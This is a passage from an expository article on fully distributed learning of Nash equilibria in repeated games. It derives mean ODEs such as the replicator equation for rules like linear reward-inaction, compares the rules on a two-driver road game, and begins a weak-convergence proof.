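# Fully distributed learning of equilibria in games and the weak-convergence method that proves it

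## The learning problem: repeated games in which players see only their own payoffs

Learning in games is the part of game theory that studies players who adjust their play as they repeat the same game. Its standard question, as stated in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), is whether players who do not know the payoffs at the start will eventually play an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Researchers on fully distributed learning study this question for players with very little information. After each round, a player knows only their own current strategy, the action they just took and the payoff it brought. Players do not see what others did or exchange messages, and nobody coordinates them centrally.

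Some real systems, such as wind farms, fit this restriction closely. Each turbine slows the wind for the turbines behind it, so the power from one turbine depends on the settings of all the others. Because engineers lack an accurate model of that dependence, they cannot simply solve for the best settings. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, use this example to motivate rules that adjust each turbine using only its own past settings and output.

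### Games, strategies and equilibria

A finite game has finitely many players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Here payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and higher is better. If payoffs are random, the payoff of a combination means its average payoff.

Take two drivers who set out at the same time every morning and choose between road A and road B. A driver alone on a road gets 2/3, and two drivers on the same road get 1/3 each:

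| | Driver 2 on A | Driver 2 on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 on A** | 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3 |
| **Driver 1 on B** | 2/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3 |

This two-road game is a small load-balancing game, in which players compete for shared machines or roads. Computer scientists usually describe such games with costs. *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms* (Bournez and Cohen, 2009) does this, and converts a cost c into a payoff between 0 and 1 with the formula (M − c)/M, where M is an upper limit on costs. If a driver alone on a road takes one hour, drivers who share a road take two hours, and M = 3, the formula gives the payoffs in the table, 2/3 and 1/3.

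A mixed strategy is a player's list of probabilities for choosing each action. A pure strategy puts probability 1 on a single action, and a corner is a profile (one strategy for each player) in which everybody does that. Write x for the probability that the first driver takes road A and y for the probability that the second driver does. The players randomise independently, so an expected payoff is the average over all combinations, each weighted by its probability. For the first driver, road A is worth

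y · 1/3 + (1 − y) · 2/3 = (2 − y)/3

and road B is worth (1 + y)/3. The advantage of A over B is therefore (1 − 2y)/3. It is positive when the second driver favours B, negative when the second driver favours A, and zero at y = 1/2. The second driver's advantage from A is (1 − 2x)/3 by the same reasoning.

A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff against the strategies the others are using. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response, so no player gains by changing only their own. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning*, call the equilibrium strict if every such change lowers that player's expected payoff. A strict equilibrium is always a corner, meaning that each player uses a single action with certainty. A player who mixes two actions at an equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both,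 or they would drop the worse one, so they could switch entirely to either without losing anything.

The two-road game has three equilibria. At (x, y) = (1, 0) and (0, 1), the drivers use different roads and each gets 2/3. Either would get only 1/3 by switching, so both equilibria are strict. At the mixed equilibrium (1/2, 1/2), each driver gets 1/2 on average whichever road they choose, so it is not strict. At the other two corners, (1, 1) and (0, 0), both drivers use the same road. These are not equilibria, since either driver would gain 1/3 by switching, but they still matter because a driver who has stopped trying road B no longer collects evidence that it is better.

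Random learning rules tend to come near equilibria without reaching them exactly, so the theory needs an approximate notion of equilibrium. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, uses an additive definition, under which no player in an ε-equilibrium can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. At (0.9, 0.1) each driver could gain 0.1 × 0.8/3, or about 0.027, by giving up the occasional trip on the wrong road. Bournez and Cohen measure the possible gain as a fraction of the player's current cost, which requires an ε of about 0.068 for the same profile. Two theorems that guarantee an "ε-equilibrium" may therefore guarantee different things. The ε-equilibria also fill whole regions, one of which surrounds the mixed equilibrium at (1/2, 1/2), so a proof that a rule reaches some ε-equilibrium does not show whether the drivers ever settle on different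 roads.

### How much a player may know

A player with full information knows every player's payoff table. Two drivers with this information could compute an equilibrium before leaving home, although the computation is hard in large games and they would still have to agree on which equilibrium to play.

In other settings, each player instead knows their own payoff table and observes the others' actions. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a dynamic uncoupled when no player's adjustment depends on the other players' payoff functions. Fictitious play is an example, in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the others' past actions. *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games* (2025) includes a setting with slightly less information, in which agents still observe one another's actions but must learn their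 own reward functions from the rewards they receive. On a network, players can also be limited to observing only their neighbours.

At the lowest level of information, a player sees only their own past actions and the payoffs these brought. Talebi compares the game at this level to a black box, since the player need not know how many others are playing. The subtitle of Foster and Young's *Regret testing* (2006) is "learning to play Nash equilibrium without knowing you have an opponent". Unfortunately, the terminology is inconsistent. Foster and Young write "radically uncoupled"; Talebi, like Shah and Marden, writes "completely uncoupled"; and others write "payoff-based". Li and colleagues write "uncoupled", which Hart and Mas-Colell use for players who may watch everybody's strategies. Anyone comparing two convergence claims has to check which meaning applies.

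A fully distributed rule is narrower still. In Shah and Marden's definition a completely uncoupled rule may use a player's entire history. A fully distributed rule uses only the latest round and the current strategy, and has the form

q(t+1) = q(t) + b · F(r(t), s(t), q(t)),

where q(t) is the player's mixed strategy in round t, s(t) the action drawn from it, r(t) the payoff received, b a small positive step size, and F a function chosen so that q remains a list of probabilities. The strategy itself is the only memory. This has a practical advantage, which Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, stresses: because choices pass through a slowly moving strategy, one freak payoff cannot cause an abrupt change of behaviour. Chasparis's own rule adds a single number to the memory, a slow running average of past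 payoffs against which the player judges the latest one.

### Why not simply play a best response?

To choose a best response, the first driver must know whether (1 − 2y)/3 is positive, which requires knowing both the payoff table and y. A player who sees only their own payoffs knows neither. Noisy payoffs make the problem harder. Suppose a driver gets 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late, and arrives on time with probability 2/3 when alone and 1/3 when sharing, so that the average payoffs match the table. If the other driver is equally likely to be on either road, there is still a one in three chance that a driver who arrives late was alone. The trip also gives no information about the road not taken.

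Computing an exact best response requires a global description of the system. Bournez and Cohen say this of best responses in general, which is a little too strong, because a player can approximate one from their own payoffs. The player keeps an estimate of each action's payoff, updates it whenever they use that action, and favours the actions with higher estimates. Bournez and Cohen analyse a rule of this kind in *Stochastic Learning of Equilibria in Games*. Its resting points are equilibria of a game with slightly altered payoffs. The estimates go stale because the other players are learning too, so the player has to keep using inferior actions now and then to refresh them.

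Players can fail to reach an equilibrium even when they see everything. Suppose both drivers start on road A, and each day each plays the best response to what the other did the day before. Both move to B, then both move back to A, and so on forever. Researchers often avoid this by letting players move in turn, but then somebody has to make sure they follow the order.

In the same example, each driver uses road A on exactly half the days, which matches the mixed equilibrium at (1/2, 1/2). Yet the drivers collide every morning and get 1/3, whereas independent coin flips would have given them 1/2 on average. Talebi therefore distinguishes between the long-run record of play approaching an equilibrium set and the players' choice probabilities in each period approaching one. Theorems about fully distributed rules aim at the second, more demanding kind of convergence, that of the strategies q(t).

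Those theorems also assume that everybody follows the rule. If the first driver takes road A every day, the second gets 1/3 on A and 2/3 on B, learns to take B, and the pair still ends at a strict equilibrium. If the first driver tosses a coin every morning, both roads give the second driver 1/2 and there is nothing to learn. Shah and Marden study such deviants for a more ambitious goal, maximising the sum of all payoffs. They take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5, and make one player always cooperate. The other player, using a rule designed to maximise the total, learns to defect for 0.8, and the cooperator gets nothing. They also prove that no completely uncoupled rule withstands such a player in every game of the broad class they consider, where any group of players can affect somebody outside it. The result is about total payoff and does not carry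 over directly to equilibrium, but it is a reason to worry about faulty or selfish components in an engineered system.

### From learning automata to differential equations

The rules descend from learning automata, simple devices that choose among actions and adapt to success and failure. Michael Tsetlin studied them in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s as machines with a finite number of internal states. Later researchers replaced the states with a probability for each action. One resulting rule was linear reward-inaction, which moves the strategy a fraction of the way toward the action just played, where the fraction is b times the payoff received. Early work usually studied one automaton in a random environment. In a game, each automaton's environment includes other automata that are also changing.

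Sastry, Phansalkar and Thathachar (1994) proved the central result for that case in *Decentralized learning of Nash equilibria in multi-person stochastic games with incomplete information*. Their players receive random payoffs from an unknown distribution and do not know the other players' strategies or moves. A stationary point of their algorithm is a strategy profile at which the average change is zero, and they proved that every stable stationary point is a Nash equilibrium. They also proved that in games with a common payoff the algorithm always converges to a desirable solution. The two-road game is one of these, since both drivers always receive the same amount.

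Bournez and Cohen took up this work in 2009 and presented a short version at a symposium in Paris in October 2012. They widened the family of rules, identified classes of games in which the average motion settles, and bounded the expected time to an approximate equilibrium. They also disputed a convergence theorem in the earlier work, arguing that the process may converge to an unstable stationary point that is not an equilibrium. In the two-road game, the corners where both drivers take the same road are such points. Research continues, and Chasparis's August 2026 revision includes guarantees for weakly acyclic games, in which some sequence of improving moves by single players always leads to a pure equilibrium.

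Approximating the random process by an ordinary differential equation, the mean ODE, makes the analysis tractable. When b is small, a strategy changes little over a short run of rounds, so the random updates in that run are drawn from nearly the same probabilities and their noise largely averages out. Over many rounds, the small average updates add up to a path that approximately follows the solution of the mean ODE.

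To design a learning rule, or to check a claim about one, one takes the function F, computes the expected update per round, divides it by b and lets b go to 0, which gives the mean ODE. The next step is to prove that the random path follows the ODE as b shrinks. The standard tool is weak convergence, the convergence of the probability distributions of whole paths. This proof works for any finite game, including games in which the solution of the ODE cycles forever, so it does not by itself establish convergence to an equilibrium. No choice of F avoids this problem in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that uncoupled dynamics, in which each player's motion does not depend on the other players' payoff functions, are not guaranteed to converge to Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one, and the mean ODE of a fully distributed rule is uncoupled. One therefore also has to check whether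 the game belongs to a class in which the motion settles, such as potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from a change of action.

Two questions remain open, where the process ends up after a very long time and how many rounds it takes. The weak-convergence proof covers only a fixed stretch of ODE time, so the first question needs a separate argument, and the main worry there is the bad corners. As for the second, one unit of ODE time takes 1/b rounds of play, or a hundred mornings on the road if b is 0.01. A smaller b makes play follow the ODE more closely but requires more rounds.

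## Choosing an update rule and working out its average motion

The designer of a fully distributed rule, q → q + b·F(r, s, q), chooses the function F, which determines the direction in which strategies drift on average. Bournez and Cohen allow F to include its own randomness and to depend slightly on b. The components of F must sum to zero, and no step may push a probability below 0 or above 1.

To find the average motion, fix everybody's strategies, written together as Q. Then average F over everything random in the round, which means the player's own draw, the other players' draws and any noise in the payoff. As b goes to 0, the average for player i approaches a function G_i(Q), and the mean ODE for that player's strategy q_i is

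dq_i/dt = G_i(Q).

F uses only player i's own information, but G_i depends on every player's strategy because the others' choices affect the payoff r. No player therefore has enough information to write down the equation the players follow.

### Reward-inaction and the replicator equation

Linear reward-inaction uses F = r(e_s − q), where s is the action just played and e_s is the strategy that plays s with certainty. The probability of s rises from q_s to q_s + br(1 − q_s), and the probability of every other action j falls from q_j to q_j − br·q_j. The new strategy is a weighted average of the old one and e_s, with weights 1 − br and br, so it remains a valid strategy as long as br lies between 0 and 1. A payoff of 0 changes nothing, hence "inaction", and even a poor payoff never lowers the probability of the action that produced it.

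It may seem odd that such a rule ever learns that an action is bad. The averaging shows how it does. Write u_j for the expected payoff of action j against the others' current strategies, and follow the probability of one action ℓ. With probability q_ℓ the player plays ℓ, and q_ℓ then rises by b·u_ℓ(1 − q_ℓ) on average. With probability q_j the player plays some other action j, and q_ℓ then falls by b·u_j·q_ℓ on average. Adding these up gives

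E[change in q_ℓ] = b·q_ℓ(1 − q_ℓ)u_ℓ − b·q_ℓ·Σ_{j≠ℓ} q_j u_j.

The first term contains −b·q_ℓ·(q_ℓ u_ℓ), which is exactly the term missing from the sum. Moving it there makes the sum run over all actions:

E[change in q_ℓ] = b·q_ℓ(u_ℓ − Σ_j q_j u_j) = b·q_ℓ(u_ℓ − ū),

where ū is the player's average payoff. Dividing by b gives the replicator equation,

dq_ℓ/dt = q_ℓ(u_ℓ − ū).

An action loses probability when its payoff is below average, because the player reinforces the other actions more. Bournez and Cohen write the equation with a minus sign because they work with costs. For this rule the average step is exactly proportional to b, so there are no higher-order terms to drop as b → 0.

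In the two-road game the advantage of road A for the first driver is (1 − 2y)/3, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)/3,  dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)/3.

Take x = 0.6, y = 0.4 and b = 0.1. If the first driver takes A and the second takes B, each gets 2/3, and x rises by 0.1 · 2/3 · 0.4 to about 0.627. The four possible mornings are:

| Driver 1, driver 2 | Probability | Payoff to each | Change in x |
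|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.24 | 1/3 | +0.0133 |
| A, B | 0.36 | 2/3 | +0.0267 |
| B, A | 0.16 | 2/3 | −0.0400 |
| B, B | 0.24 | 1/3 | −0.0200 |

The changes in x, weighted by their probabilities, add up to 0.0016, which matches the ODE (0.24 · 0.2/3, times 0.1). The expected change in y is −0.0016, so the drivers drift towards different roads on average. But the standard deviation of a single morning's change in x is about 0.025, sixteen times the drift. If the drift and the noise stayed at these values, the accumulated drift would take about 250 mornings to equal the standard deviation of the accumulated noise.

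Biologists used the replicator equation long before anyone connected it to learning automata. In biology, q_ℓ is the share of a population that follows behaviour ℓ, and it grows when that behaviour produces more offspring than average. *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) applies a psychological model of reinforcement, developed by Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller in the 1950s, to a game and shows that it converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit. In their interpretation, the shares are one player's probabilities of choosing each behaviour, so evolutionary game theory doesn't require a population that reproduces.

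Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004), in *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, asked which rules guarantee that some aspect of a player's performance improves from one period to the next when the player has little information. They found many such rules, all related to the replicator equation. Reward-inaction shows why this is plausible, since its average motion follows that equation. If the other players keep their strategies fixed, the replicator equation raises a player's average payoff at the rate Σ_ℓ q_ℓ(u_ℓ − ū)², the variance of the payoffs across actions, which is never negative. In a game the other players also change their strategies, so this property does not establish convergence.

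Some versions of the rule measure payoffs against a reference level Γ, so that a payoff below Γ lowers the probability of the action that produced it. *Distributed Strategic Learning with Application to Network Security* (Zhu, Tembine and Başar, 2011) replaces r by a scaled r − Γ. Subtracting the same number from every payoff doesn't change u_ℓ − ū, so Γ cancels in the average and the ODE is again the replicator equation up to a change of speed. However, a single step can now make a probability negative. An action with probability 0.01 that draws the worst possible payoff, scaled to −1, would move to 0.01 − 0.1 · 0.99 = −0.089. To prevent this, the designer has to add a guard or keep Γ at or below the lowest payoff.

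### Keeping every action in play

The replicator equation multiplies everything by q_ℓ, so an action with probability 0 never comes back, and every corner is a rest point whether or not it is an equilibrium. Bournez and Cohen's perturbed rule addresses this. With probability α the player applies reward-inaction. Otherwise the player picks an action j uniformly from their m actions and uses F = b(e_j − q), which moves the strategy by b² instead of b. The average step divided by b is

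α·q_ℓ(u_ℓ − ū) + (1 − α)·b·(1/m − q_ℓ).

The second term vanishes as b goes to 0, which leaves the replicator equation slowed by the factor α. With α = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the expected change in x at (0.6, 0.4) is 0.00134, of which the random perturbation accounts for −0.0001. The perturbation keeps the random process from stopping for good at corners but does not appear in the mean ODE, so two rules with the same ODE can behave differently in the long run.

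Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos built a rule whose correction survives the limit. The update in *Penalty-Regulated Dynamics and Robust Learning Procedures in Games* (2013) is, in its simplest form,

q_ℓ → q_ℓ + b·[r(I_ℓ − q_ℓ) − T·q_ℓ(log q_ℓ − Σ_j q_j log q_j)],

where I_ℓ is 1 if the player has just played ℓ and 0 otherwise, and T is a positive constant. The first part is reward-inaction. The second depends only on the player's own strategy and pushes rare actions up, since log q_ℓ is very negative when q_ℓ is small. As it does not depend on the draw, it passes straight into the ODE:

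dq_ℓ/dt = q_ℓ(u_ℓ − ū) − T·q_ℓ(log q_ℓ − Σ_j q_j log q_j).

With T = 0 this is the replicator equation. With T > 0 the boundary repels every solution that starts inside. The random process also stays away from the boundary. Coucheney and colleagues proved that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the step size is small enough, no action's probability ever falls below some positive floor.

For the first driver the equation reads

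dx/dt = x(1 − x)·[(1 − 2y)/3 − T·log(x/(1 − x))].

At x = 0.6, y = 0.4 and T = 0.1, the advantage of road A is 0.067, and the penalty reduces this by 0.041. With b = 0.1, the expected change in x therefore falls from 0.0016 to about 0.0006.

The extra term looks arbitrary, but it comes from a natural picture of a player with a fading memory. Suppose the player keeps a score v_ℓ for each action, adds up its payoffs over time, and discounts old payoffs at rate T, so that dv_ℓ/dt = u_ℓ − T·v_ℓ. The player then chooses with the logit rule, under which the probability of ℓ is proportional to exp(v_ℓ). Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

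(dq_ℓ/dt)/q_ℓ = dv_ℓ/dt − Σ_j q_j·dv_j/dt = u_ℓ − ū − T·(v_ℓ − Σ_j q_j v_j).

Since v_ℓ equals log q_ℓ plus a number common to all actions, this is the penalty-regulated equation. T is therefore the rate at which the player forgets past payoffs. *Entropy-driven dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013), the research report that preceded the paper, points out that discounting does not require the player to remember the whole past, because each period the player shrinks the old score by a fixed factor and adds the new payoff.

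In continuous time it makes no difference whether a player tracks scores or strategies, but it does matter for players who see only their own payoffs. Such a player observes the payoff of one action at a time, so the score version has to divide each update by that action's probability to keep the average update correct. At probability 0.01, this multiplies the step by 100. Coucheney and colleagues could not rule out that the scores blow up, so they update the strategy directly, which cancels the division.

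### Logit equilibria as rest points

Setting the bracket in the driver's equation to zero gives x/(1 − x) = exp((1 − 2y)/(3T)). In general, the rest points inside the strategy space are the profiles in which every player plays each action ℓ with probability proportional to exp(u_ℓ/T). Such a profile is a logit equilibrium, the most common example of a quantal response equilibrium. Every action has positive probability, and better actions have more.

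A logit equilibrium is also an exact Nash equilibrium of a modified game, in which each player's payoff includes a bonus for unpredictability. The bonus is T times the entropy −Σ_ℓ q_ℓ log q_ℓ, which is zero for a pure strategy and largest for a uniform one. Maximising Σ_ℓ q_ℓ u_ℓ − T·Σ_ℓ q_ℓ log q_ℓ subject to the probabilities summing to 1 requires u_ℓ − T·log q_ℓ to be the same for every action, which gives the logit formula. As T goes to 0, the bonus disappears and the logit formula approaches a best response.

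In the two-road game, any rest point other than the coin flip has y = 1 − x, and m = 2x − 1 then satisfies m = tanh(m/(6T)). For T below 1/6 there are three rest points, the coin flip at (1/2, 1/2) and two others near the strict equilibria. At T = 0.1 the others are about (0.954, 0.046) and its mirror image, and at T = 0.05 about (0.999, 0.001) and its mirror image. Above 1/6 only the coin flip remains, and the drivers no longer learn to avoid each other. Coucheney and colleagues found the same kind of threshold, at about 0.935, in a two-player example with different payoffs. So T has to be small compared with the payoff differences in the game, which the players do not know.

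Bournez and Cohen's rule based on payoff estimates, a smoothed best response, reaches logit equilibria by another route. The player stores no strategy, only an estimate v_ℓ for each action, and chooses ℓ with probability

σ_ℓ = exp(v_ℓ/κ) / Σ_j exp(v_j/κ),

where κ plays the part of T. After playing s, the player updates only that estimate, v_s → v_s + b(r − v_s). Action ℓ comes up with probability σ_ℓ, and its estimate then moves by b(u_ℓ − v_ℓ) on average, so the mean ODE is

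dv_ℓ/dt = σ_ℓ(u_ℓ − v_ℓ).

Here u_ℓ is the payoff of ℓ when the others play their own σ. Because σ_ℓ is never 0, the ODE rests only where v_ℓ = u_ℓ for every action, and putting this into the choice formula gives a logit equilibrium with κ in place of T. (Bournez and Cohen's formula for the perturbed game starts from the cost c_i, and it describes this equilibrium only if c_i stands for a payoff.)

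This rule can make a driver less likely to repeat a choice that gave a low payoff. Let κ = 0.1, and suppose the first driver's estimates are 0.5405 for A and 0.5 for B, so x = 0.6. If the driver takes A and has it alone, the estimate for A rises and x becomes about 0.630, close to the 0.627 that reward-inaction gives. If the driver takes A and shares it, the payoff of 1/3 is below the estimate and x drops to about 0.549, whereas reward-inaction would have raised it to 0.613.

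The factor σ_ℓ in the ODE makes the estimates of rarely played actions adjust slowly. *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* analyses learners who keep such estimates. It finds that they cannot generally play a Nash equilibrium, but that with smooth best responses they can reach a "Nash distribution", a perturbed equilibrium of the logit type. Dividing each update by the probability of the action removes σ_ℓ, but has the drawback already described for scores.

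A player can also store both estimates and a strategy and let the estimates learn much faster. Leslie and Collins (2002), in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, built a rule of this type. By the time the strategy has moved noticeably, the estimates have caught up with the true payoffs, so the strategy follows the smooth best response dynamics,

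dq_ℓ/dt = exp(u_ℓ/κ)/Σ_j exp(u_j/κ) − q_ℓ.

At (0.6, 0.4) with κ = 0.1, the first driver's smooth best response is 0.661. A step of b = 0.1 therefore raises x by 0.006, almost four times the average increase under reward-inaction.

A rule that uses payoff estimates need not lead to logit equilibria. One of the rules in Zhu and colleagues multiplies each probability by (1 + b) raised to the power of that action's estimated payoff and then rescales. For small b, this multiplies q_ℓ by roughly 1 + b·v_ℓ before rescaling, and the ODE is again the replicator equation. With accurate estimates, x would rise from 0.6 by about 0.0015 whichever road the other driver took that morning. The estimates average out the random variation that makes reward-inaction so noisy. The weakness is again that estimates can be out of date, here for a road the driver has almost stopped using.

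Reward-inaction can therefore settle exactly on a strict equilibrium and needs no memory beyond the strategy, but it can also get stuck at a corner. Logit rules do not get stuck there, but players who use them never stop making mistakes. At T = 0.1 the two drivers still collide on about 9% of mornings, and each gets 0.637 on average instead of 0.667. A smaller T reduces collisions but also weakens the push away from the corners. For an engineered system with a known range of payoffs, the penalty-regulated rule is probably the better starting point, because it stores only a strategy and T can be chosen to suit that range. If the payoff differences are unknown, no value of T can be known in advance to be safe.

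### Trying a second action

Bournez and Cohen's third example does without both reinforcement and estimates. The player draws an action s from q, then also tries an action j picked uniformly, and compares the two payoffs. If j did better, the strategy moves towards e_j:

F = ν(r_j − r_s)(e_j − q),

where ν is an increasing function that is 0 for negative differences and 1 for differences above a small ε. Write w_{kj} for the average of ν when the player tries j after k. The ODE is

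dq_ℓ/dt = (1/m)·[Σ_k q_k w_{kℓ} − q_ℓ·Σ_k Σ_j q_k w_{kj}].

Bournez and Cohen say that this rule moves to a better response until the players reach an ε-Nash equilibrium. That is true if the player compares average payoffs, but not if the player compares two single payoffs, each of which depends on what the other driver happened to do.

Suppose the first driver makes two trips, one on each road, and the second driver draws a road afresh for each trip with y = 0.4. Road B beats road A when the second driver is on A during the first driver's trip on A and again during the trip on B, which has probability 0.16. Road A beats road B with probability 0.36. The average motion of x is then

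½·[(1 − x)²·0.36 − x²·0.16],

which is exactly zero at x = 0.6, although road A is better by 0.067. The reason is that the driver usually starts from A and so usually tests B, and B wins by luck often enough to cancel A's real advantage. The same calculation for the second driver shows that every point with x + y = 1 is a rest point. At (0.6, 0.4) a driver could still gain 0.027 by switching to the better road for good, so for ε = 0.02 the process can rest where it should not.

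Noise in the payoffs themselves causes further error. In the earlier example, drivers arrive on time with probability 2/3 when alone and 1/3 when sharing. If the second driver always takes B, the first should end up taking A. Under this rule, however, A beats B in 4/9 of the comparisons and B beats A in 1/9, and the motion stops at x = 2/3.

*Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models*, a textbook chapter on simulated populations, covers the same issue for agents who copy or switch to whatever did better. It derives a separate mean dynamic for each combination of decision rule and payoff used, because the choice of payoff changes the equation. A player in the two-road game can fix the rule by averaging the results on each road over many trips before comparing them. This takes longer and works only if the other driver doesn't change strategy or run tests during those trips.

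At x = 0.6, y = 0.4 and b = 0.1, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Stored between rounds | Expected change in x | Rest points inside the two-road square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-inaction | strategy | 0.0016 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Perturbed, α = 0.9 | strategy | 0.0013 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Penalty-regulated, T = 0.1 | strategy | 0.0006 | (1/2, 1/2), (0.954, 0.046), (0.046, 0.954) |
| Logit on estimates, κ = 0.1 | one estimate per road | depends on the estimates | the same three |
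| Second action, single trips | strategy, first trip's payoff | 0 | every point with x + y = 1 |

### Who updates, and how far

So far both drivers have updated every morning. Bournez and Cohen (2009) let everyone play each round but only one player update, choosing player i with probability p_i. This multiplies player i's average step by p_i, so the ODE becomes dq_i/dt = p_i·G_i(Q). With n players and equal probabilities, the path is the same but takes n times as many rounds.

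Updating one player at a time is slower, but it makes progress easier to analyze. The drivers' common expected payoff is (1 + x + y − 2xy)/3, which contains the product xy. If both strategies change at once, the change in expected payoff therefore depends on the average changes in x and y and on the average product of those changes. At (0.6, 0.4) with b = 0.1, the ODE accounts for an expected rise of 0.00021, and the product term adds 0.00026. The product term is proportional to b², so it becomes negligible for small b. In other games it need not raise the payoff, but it is always zero if only one player moves.

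Picking exactly one player per round needs some shared signal, which fits poorly with a fully distributed rule. Each player can instead decide at random whether to update. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, a network attacker and a defender are each awake with some probability in each time slot and update only then. Coucheney and colleagues also let random groups of players update, with each player counting only their own updates, and their convergence result for potential games does not require synchronised players. Zhu and colleagues also allow a player to switch at random between several rules. The ODE is then the average of the separate ODEs, weighted by how often the player uses each rule. The factor α in the perturbed rule is a simple case of this.

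If players update at different rates or with different step sizes, their parts of the ODE are multiplied by different constants. The rest points stay the same, because a constant times zero is zero, but the players may reach a different one. For example, suppose the drivers start at (0.55, 0.54), both leaning slightly towards A. With equal step sizes, the replicator equation takes the first driver to A and the second to B. If the first driver's step size is twice as large, that driver reacts faster to the crowding on A and goes to B instead. For two drivers this only decides who gets which road, but in a game with a good and a bad equilibrium it could decide which one the players reach.

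### Scaling the payoffs

Reward-inaction needs payoffs between 0 and 1, so a designer often has to rescale raw payoffs or costs. An affine scaling r → c + d·r with d > 0 is safe, because c cancels in u_ℓ − ū and d only changes the speed of the ODE. Players may use different constants.

The noise does depend on how the payoffs are scaled. The two-road payoffs of 1/3 and 2/3 use only the middle of the allowed range. Stretching them to 0 and 1 triples the drift at (0.6, 0.4) to 0.0048, while the standard deviation of a single change in x rises only from 0.025 to 0.034. The noise therefore falls from sixteen times the drift to seven times. A designer should set the lowest possible payoff near 0 and the highest near 1, but this requires knowing the range of payoffs, which a player with a black box may not know.

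A curved scaling is riskier because it can change the game. The 2009 paper allows any decreasing function from costs to the range 0 to 1 and describes the resulting game as isomorphic to the original. For random payoffs, this is true only if the function is affine, because the rule averages the scaled costs, which generally gives a different result from scaling the average cost.

Suppose a driver alone on a road gets 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, while drivers who share a road get 1/3 for certain. The average payoffs are those of the two-road game, and the strict equilibria put the drivers on different roads. If reward-inaction uses the cube root of each payoff, perhaps to make small payoffs count for more, a driver alone still gets 2/3 on average, since the cube roots of 0 and 1 are 0 and 1, but sharing now counts as 0.693. The sign of the ODE flips, and the strict equilibria become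 the two corners where the drivers share a road, so the players converge to an equilibrium of the transformed game instead of the original one.

If the payoffs have no noise, applying an increasing function to them preserves each player's ranking of the actions against fixed choices by the others, so the pure equilibria are unchanged. Mixed equilibria can still change, because an opponent who randomises makes the payoffs random. For example, suppose a driver alone on A gets 1, a driver alone on B gets 2/3, and drivers who share a road get 1/3. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver takes A with probability 2/3. If the rule uses squared payoffs, the probability becomes 8/11. This doesn't happen in the plain two-road game, which has only two payoff values, because any increasing function of two values agrees with an affine one.

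## Proving that the random process follows the equation: the weak-convergence method

The mean ODE describes the average step, but two drivers experience only one random sequence of steps, and at b = 0.1 the noise in a single morning's step can be sixteen times the drift. A designer therefore needs a proof that the random strategies stay near the solution of the ODE when b is small. The proof comes from stochastic approximation, the study of recursions that take small noisy steps. Kushner and Shwartz (1983) developed it in *Weak Convergence and Asymptotic Properties of Adaptive Filters with Constant Gains* for signal-processing algorithms that keep adjusting their coefficients to noisy data, and their argument applies to learning rules with few changes. Kushner and George Yin later wrote a standard textbook on the subject, *Stochastic Approximation and Recursive Algorithms and Applications*.

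### Weak convergence of numbers and of paths

Random numbers X_1, X_2, … converge weakly to X if the expectation E f(X_n) approaches E f(X) for every bounded continuous function f. For example, if X_n always equals 1/n, the sequence converges weakly to 0, because f(1/n) approaches f(0) for every such f. This would fail if the definition also allowed discontinuous functions, such as the function that is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, because its expectation is 1 for every X_n but 0 for the limit.

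Weak convergence compares only the distributions of random variables. If X is a fair coin flip with values 0 and 1, then 1 − X has the same distribution, so a sequence that always equals 1 − X converges weakly to X even though it never equals X. This problem does not arise when the limit is nonrandom, as is the solution of an ODE from a given starting point. For example, suppose X_n converges weakly to a fixed number c, and let f(x) = min(|x − c|, 1). Since f(c) = 0, the expectation of f(X_n) must go to 0, so X_n is close to c with probability near 1 when n is large.

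To apply this to learning, we plot the strategies as a path in time, with each round taking b units. Kushner and Shwartz hold the path constant between rounds, so Q^b(t) = Q(k) for kb ≤ t < kb + b, where Q(k) is the strategy profile after round k. Bournez and Cohen connect successive profiles with straight lines. In both versions, with b = 0.01, the strategies of morning 250 appear at time 2.5.

The constant version jumps at every round and belongs to the space of right-continuous paths with left-hand limits. At a jump, such a path already has its new value, and its value just before the jump is well defined. The largest gap between two such paths is too strict a measure of distance. If one path jumps from 0 to 1 at time 1 and another does so at time 1.001, they are nearly the same path but differ by 1 between those times. In the Skorokhod topology, two paths are close if slightly stretching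 and squeezing the time axis makes the largest gap between them small.

This subtlety disappears in the limit for learning rules with small steps, because the jumps shrink with b and the limiting paths are therefore continuous. Skorokhod convergence to a continuous path is the same as uniform convergence on every bounded time interval. Weak convergence of random paths is defined as it was for random numbers, except that f is now a bounded continuous function of the whole path. A useful choice of f is the path's largest distance from the ODE solution between times 0 and T, capped at 1.

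### The proof for linear reward-inaction

Write one round of the rule for all players together as

Q(k+1) = Q(k) + b·H(k),

where H(k) contains r(e_s − q) for each player. Given Q(k), the average of H(k) is the replicator velocity G(Q(k)), and the difference H(k) − G(Q(k)) is noise with mean zero. No entry of H(k) exceeds 1 in size, because payoffs and probabilities lie between 0 and 1. All the paths start from the same profile Q(0), whatever b is.

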